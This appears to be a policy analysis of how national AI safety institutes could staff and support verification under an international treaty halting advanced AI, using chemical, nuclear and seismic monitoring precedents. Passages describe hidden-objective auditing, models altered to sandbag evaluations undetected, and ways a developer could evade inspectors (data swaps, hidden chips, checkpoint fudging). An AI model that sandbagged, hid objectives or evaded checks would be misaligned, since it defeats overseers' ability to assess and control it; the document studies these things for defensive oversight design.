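The arrangement between Brazil and Argentina is probably the closest precedent for the American and Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft, since rivals have a strong motive to inspect thoroughly. But it works partly because each country inspects the other. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would check a French or Japanese authority, which would have no right to send its own inspectors to Virginia or Guizhou.

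Trust between two neighbours also does not reassure everyone else. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, arguing that it had to protect commercial secrets, and negotiations lasted most of the year. The IAEA eventually accepted a restricted view that still let it check the flow of material. AI companies would have similar worries about inspectors reading their training code. These arguments should be settled before the treaty comes into force, because a disputed data centre could not be allowed to run for nine months during a halt.

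Regional inspectorates can spare a treaty's secretariat only a limited amount of work. If Euratom's members formed a joint chip authority, its inspectors could count chips and maintain cameras, and the secretariat's staff could repeat a random fraction of the checks. That fraction would have to stay large enough to detect a whole region cheating or ignoring violations.

### Chemical laboratories that have to pass tests

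When inspectors cannot do all the technical work themselves, they need to know which national experts to trust. The OPCW uses designated laboratories, national laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests and may analyse samples for it. It has designated about two dozen for environmental samples such as soil and water, and it designates laboratories for blood and urine separately.

In a proficiency test, the organisers send each laboratory samples to which they have added small amounts of weapons-related chemicals. The laboratory has 15 days to identify the chemicals and supply the evidence. It earns an A if it finds them all and a lower grade if it misses any, but it fails if it reports a relevant chemical that was not in the samples. To become designated, a laboratory needs two As and a B or better in its three latest tests, and outside accreditation of its quality system. It must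 then keep taking tests, and it can lose the right to receive real samples if its results slip.

In a real case, the OPCW divides each sample and sends the parts to at least two designated laboratories, along with control samples whose contents only its own staff know. The inspected country can also keep part of each sample so that it can challenge the result.

After the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain's own defence laboratory identified the poison, and the government asked the OPCW to check. The designated laboratories confirmed the finding. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different substance. The OPCW replied that its staff had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to test the laboratory. Because the OPCW used controls, other governments had a clear answer to the Russian claim, though the political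 argument continued.

### A designated laboratory for AI models

The treaty's technical secretariat could test institutes by preparing several models, training some of them to have a hidden ability or habit, and leaving the others alone. Each institute would receive the models without being told which ones had been altered, and would have a fixed time to report what it found, with logs. A false alarm would count heavily against it. Institutes that passed could then examine real models. Each real model would go to at least two institutes from different countries, along with a control model.

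Researchers have already run small versions of such a proficiency test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data. A designated institute would therefore need deep access, and a proficiency test should provide the same access the institute would have in a real case.

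A later exercise involving the UK institute gave a more worrying result. One team altered some models to perform badly on purpose when tested, which researchers call sandbagging, and another team could not reliably identify them. The OPCW would not designate a chemical laboratory with this record. Under a conditional pause treaty, a dishonest developer would want its model to sandbag.

Tests of models are also less conclusive than tests of chemicals. A chemical is either in the sample or not, and two competent laboratories with good instruments should agree. Failing to find an ability in a model is much weaker evidence that it is absent, so an institute could find every ability planted in test models and still miss one that arose naturally and that no organiser had thought of.

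A pass should therefore expire quickly, perhaps after six months, and cover only one field, such as cyber-attacks or biology. Copies of a dangerous model should not be sent to laboratories in several countries, because each copy adds a risk of theft. Visiting evaluators could instead work in the secretariat's own facility. The MIRI draft allows only the Technical Body's officials to test models, so its Article XIII would have to be changed to let designated institutes do so. The change seems worth making, because otherwise the Technical Body would have nobody to check its own evaluators.

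### What the Network has tested together

The institutes' Network has run joint testing exercises, but none had a pass mark. The pilot, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text.

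In February 2025 Singapore's institute led a second exercise, which tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Another AI model scored the answers, and people checked them. The safeguards and the automatic scoring were both more reliable in some languages than in others, which an institute testing only in English would have missed.

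A third exercise in 2025 moved on to agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyber-attacks. Nine members took part, but not the United States. They were mainly interested in the difficulties of running the tests, not the models' scores. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, claims that the US has withdrawn from joint testing commitments and that the Network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". The second judgement seems too harsh, since AISI still listed the US as a member in July 2026 and the Network's new guidance builds on a NIST document. But if the country with most of the leading developers no longer tests with the others, they will learn much less from joint exercises about how far to trust American results.

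The best published comparison of two institutes comes from a joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, which Scholefield and colleagues cite. o1 solved 45 per cent of the US team's 40 public cyber-security challenges, and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. The UK team used its own set of 47 challenges, and at one level of difficulty o1 solved 36 per cent against 46 per cent for the best comparison model. Only the US institute would have called o1 the strongest model it had tested at this work, but the two institutes could both have been right because they set different tasks.

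Some disagreement is pure chance. Suppose two institutes each give a model 100 tasks of equal difficulty, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent. The standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.07

Even if both teams did everything correctly, their scores would differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in twenty. A treaty rule that stopped development at, say, a 60 per cent success rate would therefore produce many disputes unless the institutes used far more tasks. With 1,000 tasks each, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

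### Accepting another institute's results

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results without repeating the test. Chemical regulators have done this since 1981, when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept each other's safety data if the laboratories followed common methods and passed inspections. This saves companies a great deal of money, and far fewer animals die in duplicate tests.

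AI companies would have similar reasons to support it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies will not want to arrange access differently for each institute or undergo repeated evaluations that yield the same evidence. The paper also expects institutes to specialise, for example with one working on biological risks and another on what happens inside models. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop that considered institutes as evaluators, developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers, with a network coordinating their work across borders. Specialisation only makes sense if the institutes rely on each other's findings, because a country that repeats every foreign test gains very little from the division of labour.

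The obstacle is that the methods still differ. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, finds that laboratories' deeper safety evaluations are rarely compatible and that test results are hard to compare across borders. According to AISI, the Network's members had not yet agreed in February 2026 how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. A secretariat comparing results from ten countries would need a template with very little flexibility.

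There is also an argument against too much recognition. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a research "monoculture" in which every institute depends on the same methods and therefore makes the same mistakes. Because the science is so young, a second test is worth the expense.

A sensible compromise is for states to accept each other's measurements but not necessarily each other's conclusions. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) suggests something close to this for Britain and the EU, which would align how they measure risk so that each could accept the other's results. Under a conditional pause treaty, each state could accept that a model scored 52 per cent on an agreed test and decide for itself what to do about it. Before ending a halt, states should insist on a second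 measurement by an institute from a rival country.

### A planned training run from declaration to closure

A flat ban relies less on these scores, but the national authority's reports still have to survive checking. Suppose a British company wants to train a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s. The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and the company expects to use 40 per cent of that:

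3 × 10^23 ÷ (1,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) = 758,000 seconds, or 8.8 days

The run falls between the draft's Monitored and Strict Thresholds, so it is legal with approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The run's computation would be enough to train a model with 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

The company declares its training run by sending its code, data and FLOP estimate to the national authority, which reports them to the Technical Body. The authority should first confirm that the 1,000 chips are on its register and calculate the most operations they could perform in the declared time. At full theoretical speed, they could perform 7.5 × 10^23 operations in 8.8 days, which is below the banned level. With 8-bit arithmetic, the maximum doubles to 1.5 × 10^24, which is above it. No real training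 run reaches full speed, but without knowing the number format, the authority could not rule out a violation from this calculation alone.

The authority must also check what the run starts from. A new model starts as random numbers. If the company instead loads a model that existed before the treaty, the run counts as post-training, for which the limit is 10^23 FLOP, and the same nine days of computation would exceed the limit and be illegal. A company could also try to chain several approved runs together, with each continuing from the last. An inspector can prevent both by watching the software generate the random starting numbers.

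The Technical Body's staff examine the code and data on site or through a secure link, but they cannot read all the data. A trillion tokens is around 750 billion words, which would take one person reading day and night about 5,700 years. Reviewers would have to rely on software and random samples. A random sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly include a kind of forbidden material that made up one document in a thousand, but would miss it 90 per cent of the time if it made up one in 100,000.

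A dishonest authority could help the company show reviewers a cleaned copy of the data. Comparing a hash of that copy with a hash of the files the machines load would reveal the swap. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters even one character.

The American and Chinese inspectors travel to the data centre to check the code and, if they approve it, sign. They may not take away data or storage devices. The British authority has no vote, but it controls visas, escorts and the building's security passes, so it could delay the inspectors or steer them away from a second machine room. The treaty should set a maximum delay and treat a longer one as a refusal of access.

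**Monitoring.** During the nine days, power meters would show a load of about 1.4 megawatts. Inspectors could tell from this that the chips were busy, but not what they were doing. They can learn more from checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that the company saves during training. Inspectors take two neighbouring checkpoints, rerun the training from the first on separate machines, and check whether the result nearly matches the second. Rerunning 1 per cent of this run on 100 H100s would take about 21 hours. Small differences are normal because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so the inspectors would need an agreed tolerance. A skilled cheat would try to keep any discrepancies within that tolerance.

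The national authority is most likely to miss an overrun. If the company kept going, it would cross the Strict Threshold after 29 days, and a tired official might accept the excuse that a software fault had slowed everything down. The Technical Body can order a pause, but someone on site has to carry it out.

Once a training run ends, the Technical Body can ask for the finished model and test it. The draft does not require a final report on the run, which seems like an oversight. The authority should certify the total FLOP used, list every copy of the model, and confirm what the chips are doing next. Without this report, inspectors could check the whole run and still not know that the company had started another right afterward.

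Britain's most secret computers would not fit this procedure. Article VII of the draft allows less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security, which Scher and colleagues consider necessary to win over armed forces and intelligence agencies. But a government that wanted to cheat would put its training run at one of these sites. The national authority might itself lack permission to enter, and could then report only what the defence ministry had told it.

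### Sixteen missing chips

Suppose a data centre's entry in the national register shows 1,016 H100s in March and 1,000 in June. Two servers with eight chips each are missing, and nobody has reported a transfer or obtained a certificate of destruction.

Sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, are the most that someone who had never registered them could legally keep outside a declared facility. Running at full 16-bit speed, they would take about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and about two years to reach the Strict Threshold.

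But the two-year figure is too reassuring, because the 16 chips would reach the lower limit for post-training in:

10^23 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) = 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

Someone could therefore take the servers the day after a 90-day register update, download a powerful pre-treaty model, and exceed the post-training limit before the next update was due. Monthly updates would close most of this gap and would take little effort once operators had automated their records.

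The national authority would investigate first. It would call the operator to check for an innocent explanation, such as a warranty repair or a mistyped serial number, and then visit. If another state noticed the discrepancy and complained, Article XI would give the authority's government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. After that, the complaining state could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection.

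Most discrepancies would be mistakes, which is a serious problem. In a country with a million registered chips, an error in one record per thousand would leave 1,000 chips apparently missing or misplaced at every update, enough for 62 groups of 16. An inspectorate could not treat each group as a conspiracy, so it would have to concentrate on cases where several missing chips came from the same site, or where the person who reported them broken had also bought networking equipment.

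A government that wanted to hide the chips would not report 1,000 in the first place. It would put two broken servers in the rack, copy the serial numbers onto them and go on reporting 1,016. Counting would not reveal the swap, so inspectors would have to make some of the chips perform a timed calculation. The IAEA has a standard formula for how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The number of items inspectors must test depends on how many items there are, how many are false, and what chance of missing all the false ones the inspectors will accept. With 1,016 chips, 16 of them fake, and a 5 per cent chance of missing all the fakes, inspectors must test 174 chips. They have to choose the chips themselves on the day of the inspection. If the national authority chooses them or learns the list in advance, the calculation is no longer valid.

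Taiwan complicates reporting because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Inspectors could then compare other authorities' registers with factory records supplied by Taiwan's authority, but China would have to accept figures from an office whose government it does not recognise.

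### What an authority may tell foreigners

These examples depend on the authority handing over training code, data and the locations of chips, and institutes currently share almost none of this. Thurnherr proposes that the UK and US institutes share information with the Network if it contains no company secrets and a leak couldn't help somebody build stronger AI or threaten national security. She says testing standards, software for running evaluations and definitions of an AI incident meet both conditions.

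She would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts of AI capabilities, and test results once a model is public. She would normally withhold pre-release test results, access to unreleased models, model weights, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, though an institute might share some of this with a trusted ally.

This is good advice for a voluntary network, because companies might stop cooperating if their secrets reached a competitor. Thurnherr notes that the trade-off would change if institutes could compel companies to provide information. The MIRI draft would require states to hand over much of the material that she would withhold, so the Network's current sharing practices do little to prepare its members for such a treaty.

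Britain's recent agreements with its allies go only a little further than the Network. The table sets out the three it announced in 2026.

| Partner | Date | Information | Staff and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 25 May | Capabilities and risks of new AI systems, testing practice, research findings | Joint research; staff exchanges possible |
| Canada | 13 October | Capabilities, risks and test methods; sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels | The two countries will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |
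| Norway | 12 November | Capabilities, risks and testing practice, with the national cybersecurity agencies involved on cyber matters | The two countries will explore other practical cooperation |

Britain's agreement with Australia is a memorandum of understanding between the two governments. *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks, and support for the Network. The British announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (DSIT, 2026), emphasises cyber-attacks and mentions staff exchanges. Australia's institute was still being set up when ministers signed, so Britain will presumably provide most of the expertise at first.

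Britain's closest arrangement is with Canada, with which it first agreed to work on AI safety in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds the use of "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting. The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already has secure systems and vetted staff. The two governments will also develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of AI security practices. These standards are a step towards mutual recognition, but they cover only security practices and do not oblige either country to accept the other's verdict on a model.

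The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* includes a country outside the Network. It covers testing and computing infrastructure, but the infrastructure part aims to host computers and sell new hardware, not to track chips. None of the three announcements mentions chip registers, training runs or inspections.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) does not authorise the sharing of classified information. It creates no legal obligations, provides no money, and lets either side leave with six months' notice. A country that receives confidential material should give reasonable notice before disclosing it to anybody else. These terms suit two friendly research offices, but a treaty inspectorate would need binding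 ones.

The Five Eyes channel could cause trouble under a halt treaty. Intelligence services usually share information on the condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without the supplier's permission. If Canada warned Britain about a hidden cluster in a third country, the British authority could not simply forward the warning to the Technical Body, because the Technical Body would have to give it to China. The authority would need Canada's consent, or it would have to find the cluster by other means, such as commercial satellite images or customs records, and report that evidence instead. A treaty could make this easier by letting states submit a location for inspection without explaining how they learned of it, but the Executive Council would then have to decide whether to send inspectors on very thin evidence.

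## Moving the institutes' staff and functions into an international secretariat

The secretariat of a halt treaty would need hundreds of specialists quickly, and many of the people it would most want already work for the national institutes. A government could lend staff to the secretariat, still paying them and expecting them back. It could transfer a function, such as testing models, so that the secretariat does this work for every member and the institute stops doing it. Or it could dissolve its institute and let the secretariat hire any of its staff who want to move.

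Treaty organisations often borrow staff. The IAEA uses "cost-free experts", whose own governments pay their salaries. Lending is fast and easy to reverse, but it leaves doubts about whom the experts are working for. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons relied on experts lent by governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. The UN replaced the commission that December with one whose inspectors were UN employees. The manager of a Chinese data centre would have similar doubts about an engineer employed by the UK institute, whose interim director came from GCHQ.

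Governments very rarely dissolve a national body in favour of an international one, but they can transfer a function and keep the national body. The European Central Bank has set interest rates for the euro area since 1999, but the national central banks still exist, and Germany's employs more people than the European Central Bank does.

### The seismologists who designed a monitoring system

The closest precedent comes from the ban on nuclear tests. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so detecting secret tests requires recordings from all over the world. From 1976 to 1996, the Group of Scientific Experts linked national seismology centres, tried out a shared system and supplied the design for the organisation in Vienna that now runs it.

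*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea to a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973. Two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce results and that experts needed a continuing mandate from governments. Sweden proposed a group with such a mandate to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which created it on 22 July 1976. Twenty-seven countries from both sides of the Cold War took part in its early work, although the Soviet Union missed the first session.

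Negotiations on a test ban had not yet begun, and the group's job was to specify a monitoring system that governments could use if they ever agreed on a ban. In March 1978 it proposed a system with more than 50 stations, a way to exchange data, and international centres to process it. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, points out that this is still the basic design of the treaty's system. The experts met for only four weeks a year, but between meetings hundreds of people in national institutes built stations and wrote software for the group.

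The group then ran three large tests.

| Test | Dates | Countries | Stations | International data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | The same three and Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | One, in Arlington, near Washington |

In 1984 the stations sent only short summaries, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was, over the weather services' telex network. They did not send full recordings, which contained far more information, because the technology was slow and the Soviet Union was cautious about sharing them. In July 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador proposed exchanging full recordings. According to the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR's own history, Soviet experts also began to attend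 workshops outside Geneva for the first time in many years.

The second test therefore included full recordings. According to a United Nations report, the stations supplied data for 42 consecutive days. All four centres analysed the data, and their results were very hard to reconcile. North and Stead say in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that this was a major reason for having a single centre in the next test.

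From January 1995, analysts at the prototype centre in Arlington worked seven days a week and published a list of the world's seismic events within 48 hours of the end of each day. They had listed 99,212 events by February 2000. The United States paid for the centre, and scientists from more than 30 countries helped to develop, run or assess it. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, found in *Monitoring a CTBT* that the international staff worked together efficiently. Getting countries to join was harder than he had expected, and some needed money or technical help from others. A year into the test, 42 of the 58 planned primary stations were sending data.

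### What moved to Vienna and what stayed at home

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, while the third test was running. In its final report to the United Nations disarmament conference in August 1996, the group recommended steps for an orderly handover. The new organisation's data centre in Vienna took over the daily work on 20 February 2000, and the Arlington centre kept sending it software until early 2002.

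The group's software and methods of analysis moved to Vienna, and according to Console, many of its members became staff of the Vienna secretariat or their countries' delegates to it. Dahlman, who chaired the group for most of its life, led the working group on verification in Vienna from 1996 to 2006. According to an Asan Institute biography, he spent his whole professional career, until 2000, at Sweden's defence research institute, so Sweden was in effect lending him to Vienna for the first few years.

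The stations and the national data centres stayed national. The treaty's network, which now also detects sound waves and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, has about 300 stations, including six in Norway that NORSAR operates (NORSAR, 2025). Governments also kept the most political task, which is deciding whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The Vienna centre locates and measures events and screens out those that look natural, but each government makes that decision itself, usually with advice from its own seismologists.

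In the seismologists' case, governments transferred a function, lent staff, and closed only a centre they had always meant to be temporary. The resulting network works well and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. However, the treaty has never come into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. The handover also came nearly 24 years after the group's founding, much longer than people who fear superintelligence would want to wait.

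### How far the Network resembles the group

The institutes' Network has some of the same features. National bodies do the work, have run three joint exercises, and write down what they agree on. AISI describes the UK as the Network's coordinator for 2026 and mentions neither a permanent secretariat nor a pooled budget. But the seismologists also had no large central staff for most of their twenty years. They had a chairman, a scientific secretary and three working groups, and relied on national institutes for nearly everything else.

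The seismologists' mandate mattered more. They reported to the forum where the treaty's eventual members negotiated, and Dahlman thinks this made governments willing to commit experts and pay for stations. He adds that ad hoc meetings and publications alone cannot produce substantial progress on verification. The group also had only two chairmen in 20 years, so its plans survived changes of government. The Network has no mandate from any treaty negotiation, and China, whose consent a halt would need, is not a member. China's absence is probably easier to fix than it looks, since a Chinese expert was attending the seismologists' meetings by 1986, ten years after they began.

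The seismologists practised detecting the explosions that the treaty would ban, but the Network's members do not practise detecting training runs. To play the same role, they would have to run experiments on chips. For example, each member could register the chips in one volunteer data centre and let a visiting team hide a few servers or start an undeclared training run. Teams from other countries would then use the register, power readings and reruns of declared computations to look for the hidden servers or the undeclared run.

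Such an exercise would also show how often honest inspectors disagree. North and Stead describe an experiment in May 1996 in which two teams at Arlington analysed the same data independently. Their lists differed mainly on the weakest events, which were close to the network's detection limit. With a similar result for chips, negotiators would know which violations inspectors can agree on and how large a hidden cluster has to be for them to agree on it.

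*International AI Institutions* reviews proposals for permanent central staffs for AI, all of which are older than the Network. In 2023, Geoff Mulgan and colleagues suggested a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a database of incidents and a register of important AI systems, and help countries draft laws. The review also raises the possibility of a looser arrangement, in which a new body coordinates many existing ones. This is the closest match to a secretariat for the Network. The review also reports the objection that the UN's climate panel followed almost two decades of joint scientific assessments, and AI has had nothing comparable.

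A small secretariat of ten people, at £150,000 each including overheads, would cost £1.5 million a year, about 2 per cent of the UK institute's budget. They could look after shared test sets, organise exercises and keep the work going when the coordinator changes. The Network's members would have to agree on where to put the office and whether its staff could talk to Chinese researchers. The US government, which did not take part in the latest joint exercise, might object on both points.

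### Which skills the secretariat could use

In the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body has five main areas of work. The table compares them with the skills of the institutes' staff.

| Area of work | What institute staff could do | Whom the Technical Body would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Write software for the register | Customs officers, auditors, chip engineers |
| Checking how people use chips | Read training code and rerun computations | Hardware security engineers, resident inspectors |
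| Controlling research | Judge whether a paper describes a forbidden method | Interviewers, lawyers |
| Handling intelligence | Judge whether a reported secret project is technically plausible | Analysts of satellite images and other intelligence |
| Reviewing models | Nearly all of it | Weapons specialists |

Only model review could move from the institutes more or less whole, and under a halt it would be one of the secretariat's smaller areas. In the other areas, institute staff would be a minority among people with very different training. Scher and colleagues also want the treaty's members to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips so that inspectors need fewer visits. Chip designers would have to build these mechanisms, though institute engineers could help test them.

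Scher and colleagues include a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages. Those stages would suit a gradual transfer, because the institutes could lend staff to design the checks, as the seismologists did, and governments could decide later which functions to hand over.

### Pay, tenure and nationality

An international secretariat could match what the institutes pay. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, which leaves about £89,000 after tax, or very roughly $118,000. The IAEA and the OPCW broadly follow the UN pay scale, on which an experienced specialist in Vienna or The Hague takes home about $110,000 to $130,000, usually free of income tax. But AI companies were advertising research jobs at more than $300,000 that year, not counting shares.

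A halt would narrow this pay gap by ending much of the work that companies pay so much for. Some of the companies' engineers would need new jobs, and hiring them would also keep them away from secret projects. Western governments had a similar aim in the 1990s when they funded a centre in Moscow that gave research grants to former Soviet weapons scientists. The secretariat would find recruiting hardest before the treaty came into force, while the companies were still paying top salaries.

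Limits on tenure would cause trouble for longer. The OPCW is deliberately not a place for a lifelong career, and with some exceptions its professional staff may serve for no more than seven years. The organisation in Vienna has a similar rule. Such limits stop officials from becoming entrenched and send experienced people back to national authorities. But a secretariat of 500 with this rule would have to replace about 70 people a year:

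500 ÷ 7 = 71

That is more than half the technical staff the UK institute had in June 2026, and it would recur every year of a halt that Scher and colleagues think could last for decades. A halt treaty should probably exempt the engineers who are hardest to find from any tenure limit, or let them return after a break.

Treaty organisations rarely have strict nationality quotas, but they do have to recruit widely. The UN Secretariat calculates a target range for each country by dividing posts according to three factors: 40 per cent equally among all members, 55 per cent by financial contributions and 5 per cent by population. Suppose a secretariat with 500 posts and 193 members used this formula, and the United States and China each paid half of the budget, as they might under the MIRI draft. Britain's share would be:

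(0.40 × 500 ÷ 193) + 0 + (0.05 × 500 × 0.008) = 1.2 posts

The United States and China would each get about 140 posts. The secretariat therefore could not absorb the UK institute's team and keep to the formula. The UN treats its ranges as targets, not limits, but other members would still complain if British evaluators filled thirty posts. The treaty could instead have the secretariat fill specialist posts on merit and apply the targets to the rest.

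A citizenship requirement could exclude some of the most useful people. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only citizens of member states may serve as inspectors or professional staff. If a halt treaty had the same rule and Taiwan were not a member, the secretariat could not employ Taiwanese chip engineers. Negotiators could avoid this by letting the secretariat hire any qualified person whom the Executive Council does not reject.

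### Secrets and national defence

People cannot take a government security clearance with them to an international job. An American who leaves a cleared post loses access at once, and normally has about two years to return to such a post before the government must investigate them again. An evaluator who moved from Washington to the secretariat could therefore no longer read the classified information that some tests require. The secretariat would need its own rules for protecting secrets. The OPCW makes its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but these are much weaker than a government's background check. China would not accept people merely because the United States had vetted them.

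Governments would also want to keep some evaluators for their own defence, because criminals and foreign armies could go on using existing models for cyber-attacks during a halt. A British minister, for example, would still need someone to tell her which hospitals or power stations a new attack tool could break into. She could hardly ask the Technical Body, because it would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments.

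This is a strong reason not to dissolve the institutes, but a weaker reason to refuse any transfer. A national team could work on defence while the secretariat tested new models for compliance with the treaty. But the two jobs need many of the same people, and in a crisis a government would probably recall the staff it had lent.

### Whether absorption would be wise

One argument for absorbing the institutes is that a single staff using a single method would avoid much of the difficulty of reconciling separate results. In 1991, four seismic data centres produced four sets of results that were hard to combine. Ten institutes with their own tests and thresholds would do the same, and a state accused of a violation would quote whichever result suited it. However, the later seismic network shows that common methods do not require common ownership. Ringdal reports that a mixture of national equipment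 worked well as long as every station met basic standards for formats and calibration.

Moving evaluators into the secretariat would also protect them from their own governments. After the renamings of 2025, evaluators at the British and American institutes know that an unwelcome finding could cost their institute funding. Staff of treaty organisations normally promise to take no instructions from any government. Some of the secretariat's staff would still come from AI companies, so it would need its own rules on shareholdings and on returning to industry.

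An international body is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss José Bustani, its first director-general, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back. If the institutes no longer existed, a government that gained control of the secretariat would control the only official evaluators left. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto over each other, which makes it difficult for either to take control alone, but it would not protect other countries if the two agreed to ignore a violation.

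Dependence on one country's money is another form of capture. From mid-1970 to mid-1972, the United States contributed 8.3 million kroner to NORSAR, Norway's seismic array, while Norway's research council contributed 0.22 million, less than 3 per cent of the total. In December 1970 the American funders told Norway that they would have met most of their research goals by mid-1972, and they listed closing the array permanently as one option. They changed their minds in April 1972, when a test ban looked more likely. A secretariat with two funders would be only slightly more secure.

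A single centre can also fail because of a technical fault. In 1995 a database fault at Arlington stopped analysts from producing results for the data from 8 to 14 May. Ringdal recommended backup equipment and suggested that national data centres could store copies. Under a halt, national institutes could store copies too, and they could also check the secretariat's conclusions. Ringdal saw advantages in having the seismic system assessed by experts who knew it well but did not run it. A country that had dissolved its institute would have no such experts to send.

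National work may also improve faster than the treaty's own system. Dahlman observes that the many good seismic stations scientists have built outside the official network can together monitor some areas far better than it can. He warns that systems that a treaty defines in detail risk becoming obsolete. AI changes much faster than seismology, so a secretariat that had absorbed all the evaluators could be using outdated tests within a year or two, with nobody outside able to point this out.

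Losing national capacity would matter less to countries that have little of it. Kenya, for example, would probably learn more from a good secretariat than from an office of five people in Nairobi. The seismic tests similarly helped smaller countries. Ringdal found that taking part had significantly improved the competence of national data centres. Britain and the United States would lose more, and if the treaty collapsed they would have to rebuild their institutes just as companies resumed training more powerful models.

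The best division is probably close to the one the seismologists reached. The secretariat would take over the shared methods, the central records and the routine testing of models for compliance, starting with borrowed staff and replacing them with its own within a year or two. The larger countries would keep an institute that could repeat any test that mattered to them. The seismic model fits badly in one respect, which is that it leaves the final judgement to each government. A nuclear test is over by the time anyone detects it, but inspectors may have only days to stop an illegal training run. The secretariat would therefore need the authority to declare a run illegal and order a pause, and the national institutes could dispute the finding afterwards.

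## How the institutes could be bypassed

The division of work that the seismologists reached depended on governments wanting their national experts involved, and governments planning a halt might not want that. The United States and China could check each other directly, or a government could give the inspections to its defence ministry. An institute could also lose the mandate or money it would need, or private auditors could take over its testing. The US government has already taken steps toward several of these outcomes.

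### The United States and China check each other

The MIRI draft is close to a deal between two countries, since only the United States and China initially sit on its council. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the rules, so that changes can be made quickly. They expect intelligence and police agencies to find the chips. The British and Singaporean institutes would have no seat, and the Network, which China has never joined, would have no obvious function.

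China has no single counterpart to the institutes. In 2024, AI policy researchers Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found similar work at several Chinese organizations, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association links existing universities and laboratories and serves largely as a point of contact for foreigners.

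The association does not regulate Chinese companies. That power belongs mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which since 2023 has made developers register public chatbots and assess their security. Much of the assessment concerns whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, which is little use for enforcing a halt. China would therefore have to choose or create an inspectorate too, and might well choose a security ministry. If it did, the American government would have a reason to send its own intelligence or military officers.

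The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each announced after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese text is almost the same but uses "AI" throughout. Because US officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI, the dialogue's name does not mean they are discussing a halt. Arab 48 notes that the White House document does not specify which agencies will run the incident channel or which kinds of incident it covers.

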